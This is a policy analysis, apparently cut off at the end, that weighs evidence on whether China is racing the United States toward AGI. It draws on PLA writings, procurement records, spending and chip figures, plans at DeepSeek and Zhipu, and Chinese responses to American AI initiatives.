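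The most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140 articles explains how AlphaGo worked and what similar methods might do for the military. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, explained in another article that year why he thought China should hurry. He wrote that China could catch up in mechanisation by buying equipment, and in information technology by working at it for long enough. But with AI, he wrote, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. This is close to the American argument for racing, but Hu also warned against being eager for quick success.

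AlphaGo appealed to the PLA partly because of the army's own weaknesses. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its military leaders do not fully trust their officers' judgement. They therefore have good reason to want machines that help plan battles, whatever the United States does, and AlphaGo made such machines look feasible.

None of this amounts to a demand for AGI. Kania limits her study to narrow AI, meaning systems, such as AlphaGo, that do particular tasks. Some Chinese officers write about a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, by which they mean the point at which fighting becomes too fast for human commanders to follow. General Liu expected the highest form of intelligence to combine people and machines.

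### How much the counts prove

Zeng's word counts do not separate Chinese military writing about the United States as the leader in AI from writing about it as the country China is most likely to fight. Any army's journals mention its likely opponent often. If the United States stopped all work on military AI, Chinese officers would still write about using AI against the American navy.

The counts also depend on how much each government publishes. The Pentagon publishes roadmaps, strategies and budgets, which give Chinese authors plenty of safe material. But open criticism of the PLA can damage an author's career, as Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for CSET. He therefore treats recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. An officer who thinks Chinese command software is poor may find it easier to praise the American equivalent.

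The timing of the rise in 2015 and 2016 has several possible explanations. Zeng connects it with the Third Offset and AlphaGo, but the PLA also began a major reorganisation in 2015, partly to promote new technology, and machine learning was advancing quickly worldwide. Without a comparison group, such as Chinese articles on AI in medicine, nobody can tell how much of the increase was specific to the military. AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie a year later than Zeng says, too late to explain the rise. The 1988 article also shows that an American example and a call for urgency do not always start a debate.

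Zeng probably missed much of the discussion by selecting articles by two words in the title. Bresnick searched the same database using pairs of keywords, then read titles and abstracts. He found 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022 alone, almost as many as Zeng found for 35 years. He concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI, many of them domestic. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some data on paper. Others wrote that the services struggle to share data, that exercises are a poor substitute for combat, and that Chinese sensors are much worse than the best foreign ones.

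Part of Zeng's conclusion passes this test, because most of the writers Bresnick sampled also believed that the United States was ahead. But they wrote more about problems with Chinese data and equipment, which China would need to fix even without an American rival.

Zeng acknowledges that these are also not official positions. In Dahm's view, even articles in the army's own newspaper, which have the military's tacit approval, are far from authoritative guidance. According to Bresnick, by 2024 the PLA had still not published an official account of how it intends to fight with AI.

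Zeng's sample of 140 articles ends in 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it can contain almost nothing about ChatGPT, which Zeng lists among the American achievements that shocked Chinese strategists. Chinese academics were still comparing China with the United States in 2026. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes both countries as treating AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power. But Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, was writing for a website about US–China relations, where such a comparison is expected.

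### Officers who urged caution

In the magazine *Military Digest* in 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticised the enthusiasm for military AI. They thought other authors were basing theories and reforms on a vague idea of what AI might do and a lot of imagination. They warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and set back the modernisation it was meant to help.

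Zeng found very little of this caution in the 140 articles, which overwhelmingly call for urgent action. That may reflect who writes such articles more than it reflects opinion in the PLA, since people who choose military AI as a subject usually believe in it.

Doubts are much more common in Bresnick's sample. Many of the writers worry that commanders cannot see why an AI system recommends an action, that an enemy could fool it with false data, or that it could mistake civilians for combatants. Most of the writers he cites also fear that the new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes or make a crisis harder to control. They still want China to develop these technologies, because they see AI as its best chance of winning a future war. Bresnick adds that self-censorship may have affected what they were willing to write.

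The PLA also has a political reason for restraint. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, identify human control under the Party's leadership as a defining principle of the Chinese debate. The PLA is the Party's army rather than the state's, and its leaders would have trouble accepting a system that might stop obeying them. This concern would apply more to AGI than to software that finds ships in satellite pictures.

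### What the PLA buys

CSET has collected public records of the PLA's purchases in a series of studies. The first, *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020 among more than 66,000 records from PLA units and state-owned defence companies.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a larger study covering 2023 and 2024, found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. That total is a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The total for 2020 was far smaller, but CSET's methods and records differed, so the figures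 do not show how fast purchases grew in between.

The work was spread widely, with the 25 most successful suppliers winning only 23 percent of the contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, Wang Li's employer, won 90, the most of any state-owned company. Almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that did not report any state ownership. State-owned companies' contracts averaged about $750,000, compared with $170,000 for these newer suppliers. Even the larger contracts were small by the standards of AI research. One institute in Nanjing received $5.1 million to build a system for collecting and using large amounts of data.

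Requests for bids describe what the PLA wanted in more detail. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 of them from the same two years and concentrated on those for command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA asked for:

- software to recognise submarines from sonar data
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
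- a library of faces, voices and video for making deepfakes
- a tool to translate Ukrainian documents
- a program to check phones for signs of gambling.

Most of the requests had small budgets, many had deadlines only three to six months away, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying out many ideas, expecting some to fail, and looking for suppliers outside the traditional defence industry.

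American influence on the requests is clearest in their targets. Many concern finding ships and submarines or interfering with satellites, where the PLA wants to reduce American advantages. But those advantages come from submarines and satellites that mostly have little to do with AI, so the PLA would want to find American submarines near Taiwan even if no American laboratory had built a language model.

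These purchases look like many separate applications. They lack the single goal and pooled computing power of a crash programme, and their deadlines apply to small individual projects. This counts against a simple version of the reactive view. The Third Offset and AlphaGo were powerful American cues that Chinese officers took seriously, but the visible results were a general order from Xi, many articles and, some years later, thousands of small contracts. A stronger cue might produce a different response, since neither of these two cues gave reason to think that whoever built one particular system first would win.

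CSET's records are all public, so they could not reveal a secret programme, and the PLA does appear to run secret AI projects. Kania's Hoover Institution paper mentions the 912 Project, a classified effort to develop AI-enabled submarines. It became known through English-language press reports, perhaps because someone in China wanted foreigners to hear about it. That project has a specific military use, whereas a secret military AGI programme would be a much larger undertaking and would need huge numbers of advanced chips. The public documents contain only hints of such demand. The PLA did ask for chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and it asked suppliers to install language models that Chinese companies had already built, including DeepSeek's.

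## What Chinese money, chips and laboratories are being used for

An attempt to build AGI would require money for huge numbers of chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Chinese companies are spending about twice as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as in 2025, but about a sixth of the American total. Several Chinese laboratories openly aim for AGI, and one has raised billions of dollars partly to build AI that trains its own successors. The state has instead put most of its money into chips, electricity and data centres that many companies share.

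### Spending and capacity

In early 2025, the Bank of China offered the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years, and Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three. Alibaba has since sped up its capital spending, which reached 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). At that rate, it would spend the 380 billion in under a year and a half. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its 2026 capital spending budget by at least 25%, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

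*Examining China's AI Financing* (Rhodium Group, September 2026) is the fullest count of Chinese spending, covering technology companies, AI laboratories, data-centre operators and the state-owned telecoms carriers. A narrower estimate by Goldman Sachs, in 华尔街见闻's *AI大战*, includes only the largest technology companies. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) compares private investment in China and the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) examines more than 1,000 Chinese data centres building by building.

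| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion (932 billion yuan) | About $800 billion | Rhodium Group |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | About $100 billion (four companies) | Over $750 billion (five companies) | 华尔街见闻 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | Stan |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | Everlyn and colleagues |

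The Chinese spending figures leave out some state money. Goldman Sachs notes that Beijing plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, or about 400 billion a year. Adding all of that to Rhodium Group's figure would bring the Chinese total to about a quarter of the American one. The true share is probably lower, because Rhodium Group's survey already includes the state-owned carriers, which are likely to build part of the network. The grid companies also plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan over the same five years, though that investment serves all electricity users.

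The surge is also recent. The investment bank Jefferies calculates that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 105 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a faster increase than at the big American cloud companies. Over the previous four quarters, the Chinese companies' spending grew by 30 percent and the Americans' by 76 percent.

China has more than two-fifths as much data-centre capacity as the United States, so it looks stronger on this measure than on spending. This is partly because China builds cheaply, and partly because the figure measures the electricity available to all data centres, including those that run online shops, and not the quality of their chips. The figure is also uncertain, since published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Goldman Sachs put it at 60 percent of the American level in mid-2025.

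Electricity and construction would not delay a Chinese crash programme. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that China has twice the energy capacity of the United States, and Everlyn and colleagues find that it routinely finishes a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. Large clusters of advanced chips are scarcer. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the biggest American sites are reaching a gigawatt and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai) has described a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but uses it to run finished models for customers.

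### Too few chips, or too little belief

China has spread its computing power across many cities and owners. The government may not believe in AGI and so see little reason to gather that power in one place, or it may believe in AGI but be unable to buy enough good chips. Chan gives both explanations in his testimony of April 2026, citing limited access to large-scale computing and capital as well as Beijing's own priorities.

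Some of the scatter arose because Beijing began steering data centres in 2022 towards western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. Many older centres were designed to rent small amounts of space to many customers, so China has empty data centres and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time.

The evidence suggests that a lack of chips has limited Chinese companies' AI spending. Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group, and the industry's spending jumped in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC supplied more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and several companies soon revised their plans. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*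 (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites an unnamed source who expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Zhipu had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the start-up Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Such heavy dependence on advanced chips suggests that these companies want AI for more than modest uses.

Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the government's behaviour. Concentrating chips is more useful when they are scarce, because spreading them thinly leaves nobody with enough. China was far poorer in the 1950s and responded by putting the bomb ahead of other projects. According to Everlyn and colleagues, in September 2026 Chinese companies were renting hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies alone, on top of those they had at home. Together these chips would probably be more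 than enough for one laboratory to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones. But they are divided among rivals, and Beijing has not publicly ordered the companies to share them.

Money is a better test of Beijing's intentions than chips, because Beijing controls the largest banks and could finance a laboratory much more easily than it could produce an advanced chip. Chinese laboratories need financing. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Logan Wright of Rhodium Group thinks a lack of financing will probably limit Chinese AI more than a lack of chips in the long run. But he and his co-author expect even a more aggressive round of state investment to go to chips rather than the leading laboratories.

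That preference counts against the view that Beijing is already racing for AGI, though a patient government that believed in AGI might reasonably build the chip industry first. It will be easier to tell which explanation is right once Chinese factories make plenty of good chips. If Beijing still leaves the chips scattered then, scarcity was not the main reason for its preference. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that domestic computing power was developing "faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Chinese suppliers still cannot keep up with demand.

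### What Chinese scientists were already studying

Chinese research on general AI began before both ChatGPT and the American chip controls. CSET examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in Chinese and English, for work that might lead to general AI. Most of the papers concerned routine applications, but CSET found a significant body of research on what it called precursor technologies and concluded that China's claims to be working on general AI were "genuine". The researchers were spread across many institutions, with the largest concentration around Beijing. Foreign contributions helped the work but did not drive it.

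This is good evidence that Chinese scientists did not need a race with the United States to become interested in AGI, but weaker evidence of the state's interest, because the state funds research on almost everything. CSET also describes AGI as "broadly capable" AI, which is an easier standard than human level. A technique that might lead to AGI can also have many ordinary uses.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a later CSET study, describes a more practical effort. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for general AI that would serve local industry. In November 2022 a second group, led by Peking University, opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), a virtual society of millions of simulated people. Its developers want it to help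 officials test policies, monitor people's movements and spot trouble early.

The developers believe AI will become more general by learning from a real city than by reading the internet. The state supports the idea. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included related simulations in its guide for AGI projects. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the second institute opened, so it cannot have inspired either project. The Wuhan work is therefore some of the best evidence for the self-starting view.

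Wuhan has a state-backed research programme that includes general AI among its aims, but the programme's resources are those of a municipal service. Equipment on that scale does not support the conclusion of Hannas and colleagues that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI. The city's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do if the figure counts operations in the way usual for AI, and it served some 300 companies. The wider city was due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, 75 times as much, but over several networks and for many purposes.

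### DeepSeek

The private laboratories state their aims more plainly. In July 2026 a 42-page transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors spread across Chinese social media. It was generated by software that did not distinguish the speakers, from a recording dated 20 May that has never surfaced (姚, 2026, *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*). DeepSeek did not confirm that the document was real (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institutional investor in the company vouched for it to the reporters 李 and 温 (2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the leak (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*).

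In the transcript, Liang tells the investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" (主线) to AGI and treats its products as by-products. He says that in 2025 the industry learned to make models reason step by step, and that in 2026 it is building agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. He expects the next step to be models that keep learning as they work. Such a model could do everything people can do, including developing its own next version, although he expects this change to be gradual. Robots would come last. He also wants each DeepSeek model to help build the next one, which he calls the fastest way to AGI.

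Liang said that computing power is the only thing stopping DeepSeek from building much larger models. The company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them only one or two months old, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting the chips needed for research. Liang said that even 50 billion yuan would not be enough to pay for this.

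He was raising money, so he had good reason to stress both a grand aim and a shortage of equipment. But he had already named AGI as his goal in a 2024 interview. He also doesn't run DeepSeek as a sprint. Its staff have no performance targets, seldom work overtime and can spend half their time on whatever they like, while some Huawei staff on the lithography project sleep at their workplaces.

### Alibaba, Zhipu and AI that improves itself

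Alibaba has named superintelligence as its ultimate aim. In September 2026 Wu said the company would operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Banks estimate that it has 4 to 6 gigawatts now, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, which compares the target with Microsoft's reported plan for 38. In November, after the new American restrictions, Wu said Alibaba might lower its target. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it would want most of those data centres even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

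Zhipu has made the most explicit commitment to recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was raising about HK$39.3 billion. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes the plan, which Zhipu calls "fully self-training" (完全自训练). Each generation of its models would train in environments the previous generation built. The models would also produce and check much of their own training data and improve the software they run on.

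Sixty percent of the money, about HK$23.5 billion, is for self-improvement, Zhipu's next ordinary model, and the computing power for training models and serving customers. Chinese media incorrectly reported that the whole share would go to self-improvement.

Zhipu has already tried the third part of the plan. Its co-founder Tang Jie wrote in September that agents running on one of its models had tripled the speed of its model-serving system in two weeks. One agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the share of time lost to moving data from more than 30 percent to under 1 percent. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), Tang thinks the smallest possible loop of self-improvement now exists but the full version is still far off. People still set the goals, build the tests and review every risky change. In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026),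 Li reported that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it could make human oversight harder.

Other Chinese laboratories had started similar work without giving it that name. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* uses both cases to argue that foreigners who search Chinese announcements for "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" will miss much of the relevant work. Since then the term has become more common. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published a five-level roadmap to AI that builds its successors, according to The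 Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

### AGI through robots

Qian finds that many leading Chinese researchers expect AGI to come more from experience of the physical world than from software that rewrites itself. They imagine a loop in which a model learns from pictures and sound as well as text, then learns to predict how the world will respond to an action. A robot tries the action, and the model learns from the result. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, the heads of several state-backed institutes, and Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, hold versions of this view.

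This loop would turn much more slowly than one made only of software, because robots have to act in the physical world in real time. A crash programme based on this theory might look to Americans like an industrial policy for robots. Another CSET report, *China’s Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), finds that China is supporting such robots for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, so the same factory could serve both purposes.

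The theory also suits China, which has many factories and few advanced chips, and so has an incentive to believe that factories matter more. Qian suspects that the chip shortage, the state's interest in practical uses and sincere scientific conviction have grown together, which makes it very hard to tell belief from necessity. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University was already working on robots of this kind in the 1980s, so at least some people held this conviction before the shortage.

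Chinese laboratories disagree about the route to AGI. Liang puts robots last in his sequence of steps and considers models of the physical world unimportant for now. In an interview in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, dismisses most of those who talk about AGI as entrepreneurs using the term to raise money. A state that had settled on one technical goal would eventually have to choose between these people, but Beijing seems content to fund or tolerate all of them.

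### Could companies race without an order?

DeepSeek and Zhipu are pursuing AGI without any known order from Beijing. In *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), Lin argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. ByteDance cut the price of its main model by 99 percent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. Companies poach each other's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions, not national security, as its reason for investing.

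This contest pushes companies to improve their models but leaves them with little profit to spend on the next one. Combined revenue from China's AI models is about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. Investors are also fickle, and Zhipu, which sold new shares at HK$1,588 each in July 2026, sold more at HK$714 in September. Chinese companies can start a race by themselves, and arguably have, but they would struggle to match the American pace unless the state paid for much of it.

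A Chinese company could also prompt the state to act. If DeepSeek or Zhipu built a system that clearly did the work of the company's own researchers, China's leaders would have domestic evidence of AGI's importance. A crash programme launched in response would count as self-started, at least in the version of the counterfactual where only the US government stays silent.

### How much the laboratories copy

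The private laboratories' goals draw heavily on American ones. American companies were the first to turn each completed rung of Liang's ladder into a leading product, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek was roughly a year or more behind them. Discussion of self-improvement followed a similar pattern. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the loop in January 2026, and in March the lead developer of Xiaomi's AI model told a state-backed forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the year's biggest trend. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June, when Anthropic announced that it was getting closer to self-improvement, Chinese companies were beginning to discuss the subject more openly. The Shanghai institute's work of September 2025 came before Amodei's description, so the Chinese were not simply waiting for him, although American researchers had discussed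 the idea for decades.

In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang warns that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. Chinese laboratories can't copy advances that are kept private, so they have to make them independently or wait for their release.

The robot-based route is more independent. Researchers in Beijing proposed it as an alternative path to AGI as early as 2021. But Zhu and the executive director of the Wuhan institute both spent long careers at American universities and received grants from American defence agencies.

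If the US government had kept quiet but American companies had carried on as they did, little of this would look different, because the Chinese laboratories were following the companies. If the American laboratories had also produced nothing impressive, DeepSeek and Zhipu would probably have lacked a roadmap and most of their investors. The state institutes in Beijing and Wuhan would have continued, but slowly and on small budgets.

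### The five marks

Beijing has given no known order to build AGI. Its clearest instruction to companies is to use Chinese chips. ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on them, partly because Beijing has called for it, and the state favours them when buying for its own data centres. China's laboratories as a group have no single goal, although DeepSeek does.

Nobody has pooled the computing power either. Liang complained to his investors that too many Chinese companies were building large models and that this scattered and wasted resources. He expects competition to cut the number to about four, and did not suggest that the government should do so. Companies and their shareholders set the deadlines. Zhipu expects to spend its new money by June 2028, and Alibaba's target is for 2032.

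Secrecy is the hardest feature of a crash programme to judge. The known laboratories are open about their work. Liang says that DeepSeek will probably publish its strongest model, and Zhipu announced its plan for self-improvement to a stock exchange. Chinese companies also do much of their computing on rented foreign machines, which a secret national programme could not rely on.

A hidden programme could exist alongside them. The 50,000 GB300 chips that Liang mentioned would draw between 100 and 200 megawatts, less than 1 percent of China's data-centre capacity. Foreign analysts who watched only the electricity grid could easily miss a site of that size. The chips would be harder to hide, because Chinese companies are competing for every advanced chip and would notice if 50,000 of them went to an unidentified buyer.

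## How Beijing has responded to American AI moves since 2024

If China's leaders mainly react to the United States, they should spend and organise more after an American move that looks like racing, and less after one that looks like restraint. Americans made moves of both kinds between November 2024 and November 2026. Chinese events and plans under way at the same time could also explain each response, so no single case is a clean test. The responses are still worth comparing because the American moves ranged from a paragraph of advice to a presidential order.

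### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the top recommendation of its annual report that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In the chapter containing this recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commission also called for powers to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It asked the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

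One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, searched the commission's report for evidence. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim, and Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't racing, but he asked why the commission had left out solid evidence if it had any.

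The key findings of the commission's chapter support his view. They describe China as developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as uncrewed vehicles and decision-making, and do not mention AGI. They attribute China's technology drive partly to an international environment that its leaders see as "increasingly hostile". The commission therefore thought that foreign pressure was already pushing Beijing to develop technology, and it recommended a programme that would add to that pressure.

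Sam Altman had made a similar claim in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Lovely compares Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. Lovely notes that OpenAI's chief lobbyist was already warning of a "compute gap".

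The comparison is a good warning about how an unchecked claim can drive American policy, but it is less useful for predicting the rival's response. The Soviet Union built a huge missile force later in the 1960s, but the American build-up was not the only possible reason, because by then the Soviet Union had also backed down in the Cuban missile crisis.

Two other commissioners defended the recommendation to Axios in early 2025 without relying on Helberg's claim. Michael Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He accepted the risks, but preferred that the American government have the technology rather than the Chinese government. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and he didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead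 than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried less about light regulation than about the United States being "asleep at the switch" as China surged ahead.

This argument treats an American programme as insurance, so it can hold without proof that China is racing, but only if the programme doesn't make the danger worse. If the reactive view is right, an American Manhattan Project could provoke the Chinese one it was meant to beat. That risk mostly disappears under the self-starting and steady-course views. Neither commissioner discussed in the interview how Beijing might respond.

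The recommendation was only advice, so Beijing had little reason to respond to it. In a comment that Lovely republished, Gwern passes on Steve Hsu's account of the mood in China at about that time. Hsu, who has long promoted the idea that Chinese science would overtake the West, had been talking to investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. He found no interest in an AI arms race, and a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years of any important American result. Nobody would propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the top. DeepSeek released R1 two months after the commission's report, too soon for the report to have prompted it.

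### Stargate

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, alongside the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The companies planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Although the money was private, this was a far stronger cue than the commission's advice because it came with a sum, a timetable and the president's support.

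In the weeks that followed, the Bank of China and Alibaba both announced their large financial commitments to AI. In February Xi met leading private entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and in April he held his second study session on AI. On timing alone, this sequence is the strongest evidence for the reactive view in the period.

But DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January, the day before the Stargate announcement. R1 persuaded Chinese investors and officials that a domestic company could compete at the frontier, and it created customers for Alibaba, which rents out the computing power such models need. A state bank is also unlikely to have designed a five-year lending plan for a whole industry within days of a speech in Washington. R1 explains the meeting with entrepreneurs better than Stargate does, because Stargate gave Xi no particular reason to invite Liang.

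The later spending figures also count against Stargate as the main cause, because spending across the industry rose sharply only in 2026, when chips became easier to buy. The pace of Chinese construction followed chip supply more closely than it followed American announcements.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by proposing an international organisation for AI cooperation, and China released its own action plan for governing AI worldwide. The State Council issued the AI+ opinions a month later.

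The American plan can have changed little about China's plans except their tone and publicity, although the sequence looks like a reply and Beijing surely enjoyed the contrast. Officials could not have drafted an international plan in three days. The Shanghai conference takes place every year, and China had already put forward a governance initiative in October 2023. AI+ also predates the American plan. The premier announced it in his March 2024 work report.

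It was also an odd cue to race, because several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close. Transformer reports that one of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the prospect as a harmful "distraction" that events had more or less disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology rather than China's. The Action Plan accordingly promoted exports, data centres and government use of AI.

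China's proposals suited that contest, since they offered other countries cooperation and promoted adoption at home. In People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies whose benefits come from wide use. China's behaviour in the summer of 2025 therefore fits the steady-course view, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real American drive for AGI.

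One remark at the Shanghai conference supports the reactive view more directly. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was there when the Action Plan came out, heard a Chinese participant say that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is how a security dilemma would work inside a government. American talk of dominance could matter even without persuading Xi, by weakening the officials and scientists who would otherwise urge caution. But this is only one remark by an unnamed person, and Sacks was likely to remember it because she is a critic of the race story.

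### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The mission has several features of a crash programme, including a presidential order, shared government computers and deadlines counted in days, but it aims to speed up science across many fields, not to build AGI.

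The next major Chinese document was the five-year plan of March 2026, which included computing clusters and the "exploration" of general AI. The Party's Central Committee had approved the plan's outline in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the Genesis order, and AI+ had already put science among its main areas in August 2025. The plan's publication after Genesis therefore does not show that it was a response. The order could still have influenced some of the final wording, which officials were settling over the winter.

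Transformer reported in 2026, after the five-year plan came out, that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. By then, a US congressional commission and the president had both used the phrase "Manhattan Project", so the phrase alone does not seem to have been enough to set off a Chinese crash programme.

### The American models of 2026

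American laboratories sent stronger cues than the government did. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it considered its new model, Claude Mythos, too powerful and dangerous to release to the public, according to a CBS News report replayed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Withholding a model is an unusual cue because it suggests to Beijing that the Americans have something important but gives Chinese companies nothing to copy. Beijing could equally dismiss the announcement as advertising.

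Chinese companies began to discuss recursive self-improvement more openly that summer. Over the year, Zhipu raised billions of dollars, partly to pursue it, and total spending on AI infrastructure roughly doubled. The companies had commercial reasons for all of this, and more chips to buy, but they were plainly following the American frontier. This pattern is reactive, although the reaction came from companies rather than the state.

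The Chinese government meanwhile agreed to talk. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI and urged the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead. *Qiushi*'s essay of November 2026 suggests that parts of the Party have now done so, but it calls for safeguards rather than the all-out effort to win that Aschenbrenner feared. The newest American models came out only in the autumn of 2026, too recently for Chinese budgets to reflect them.

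### Calls to slow down

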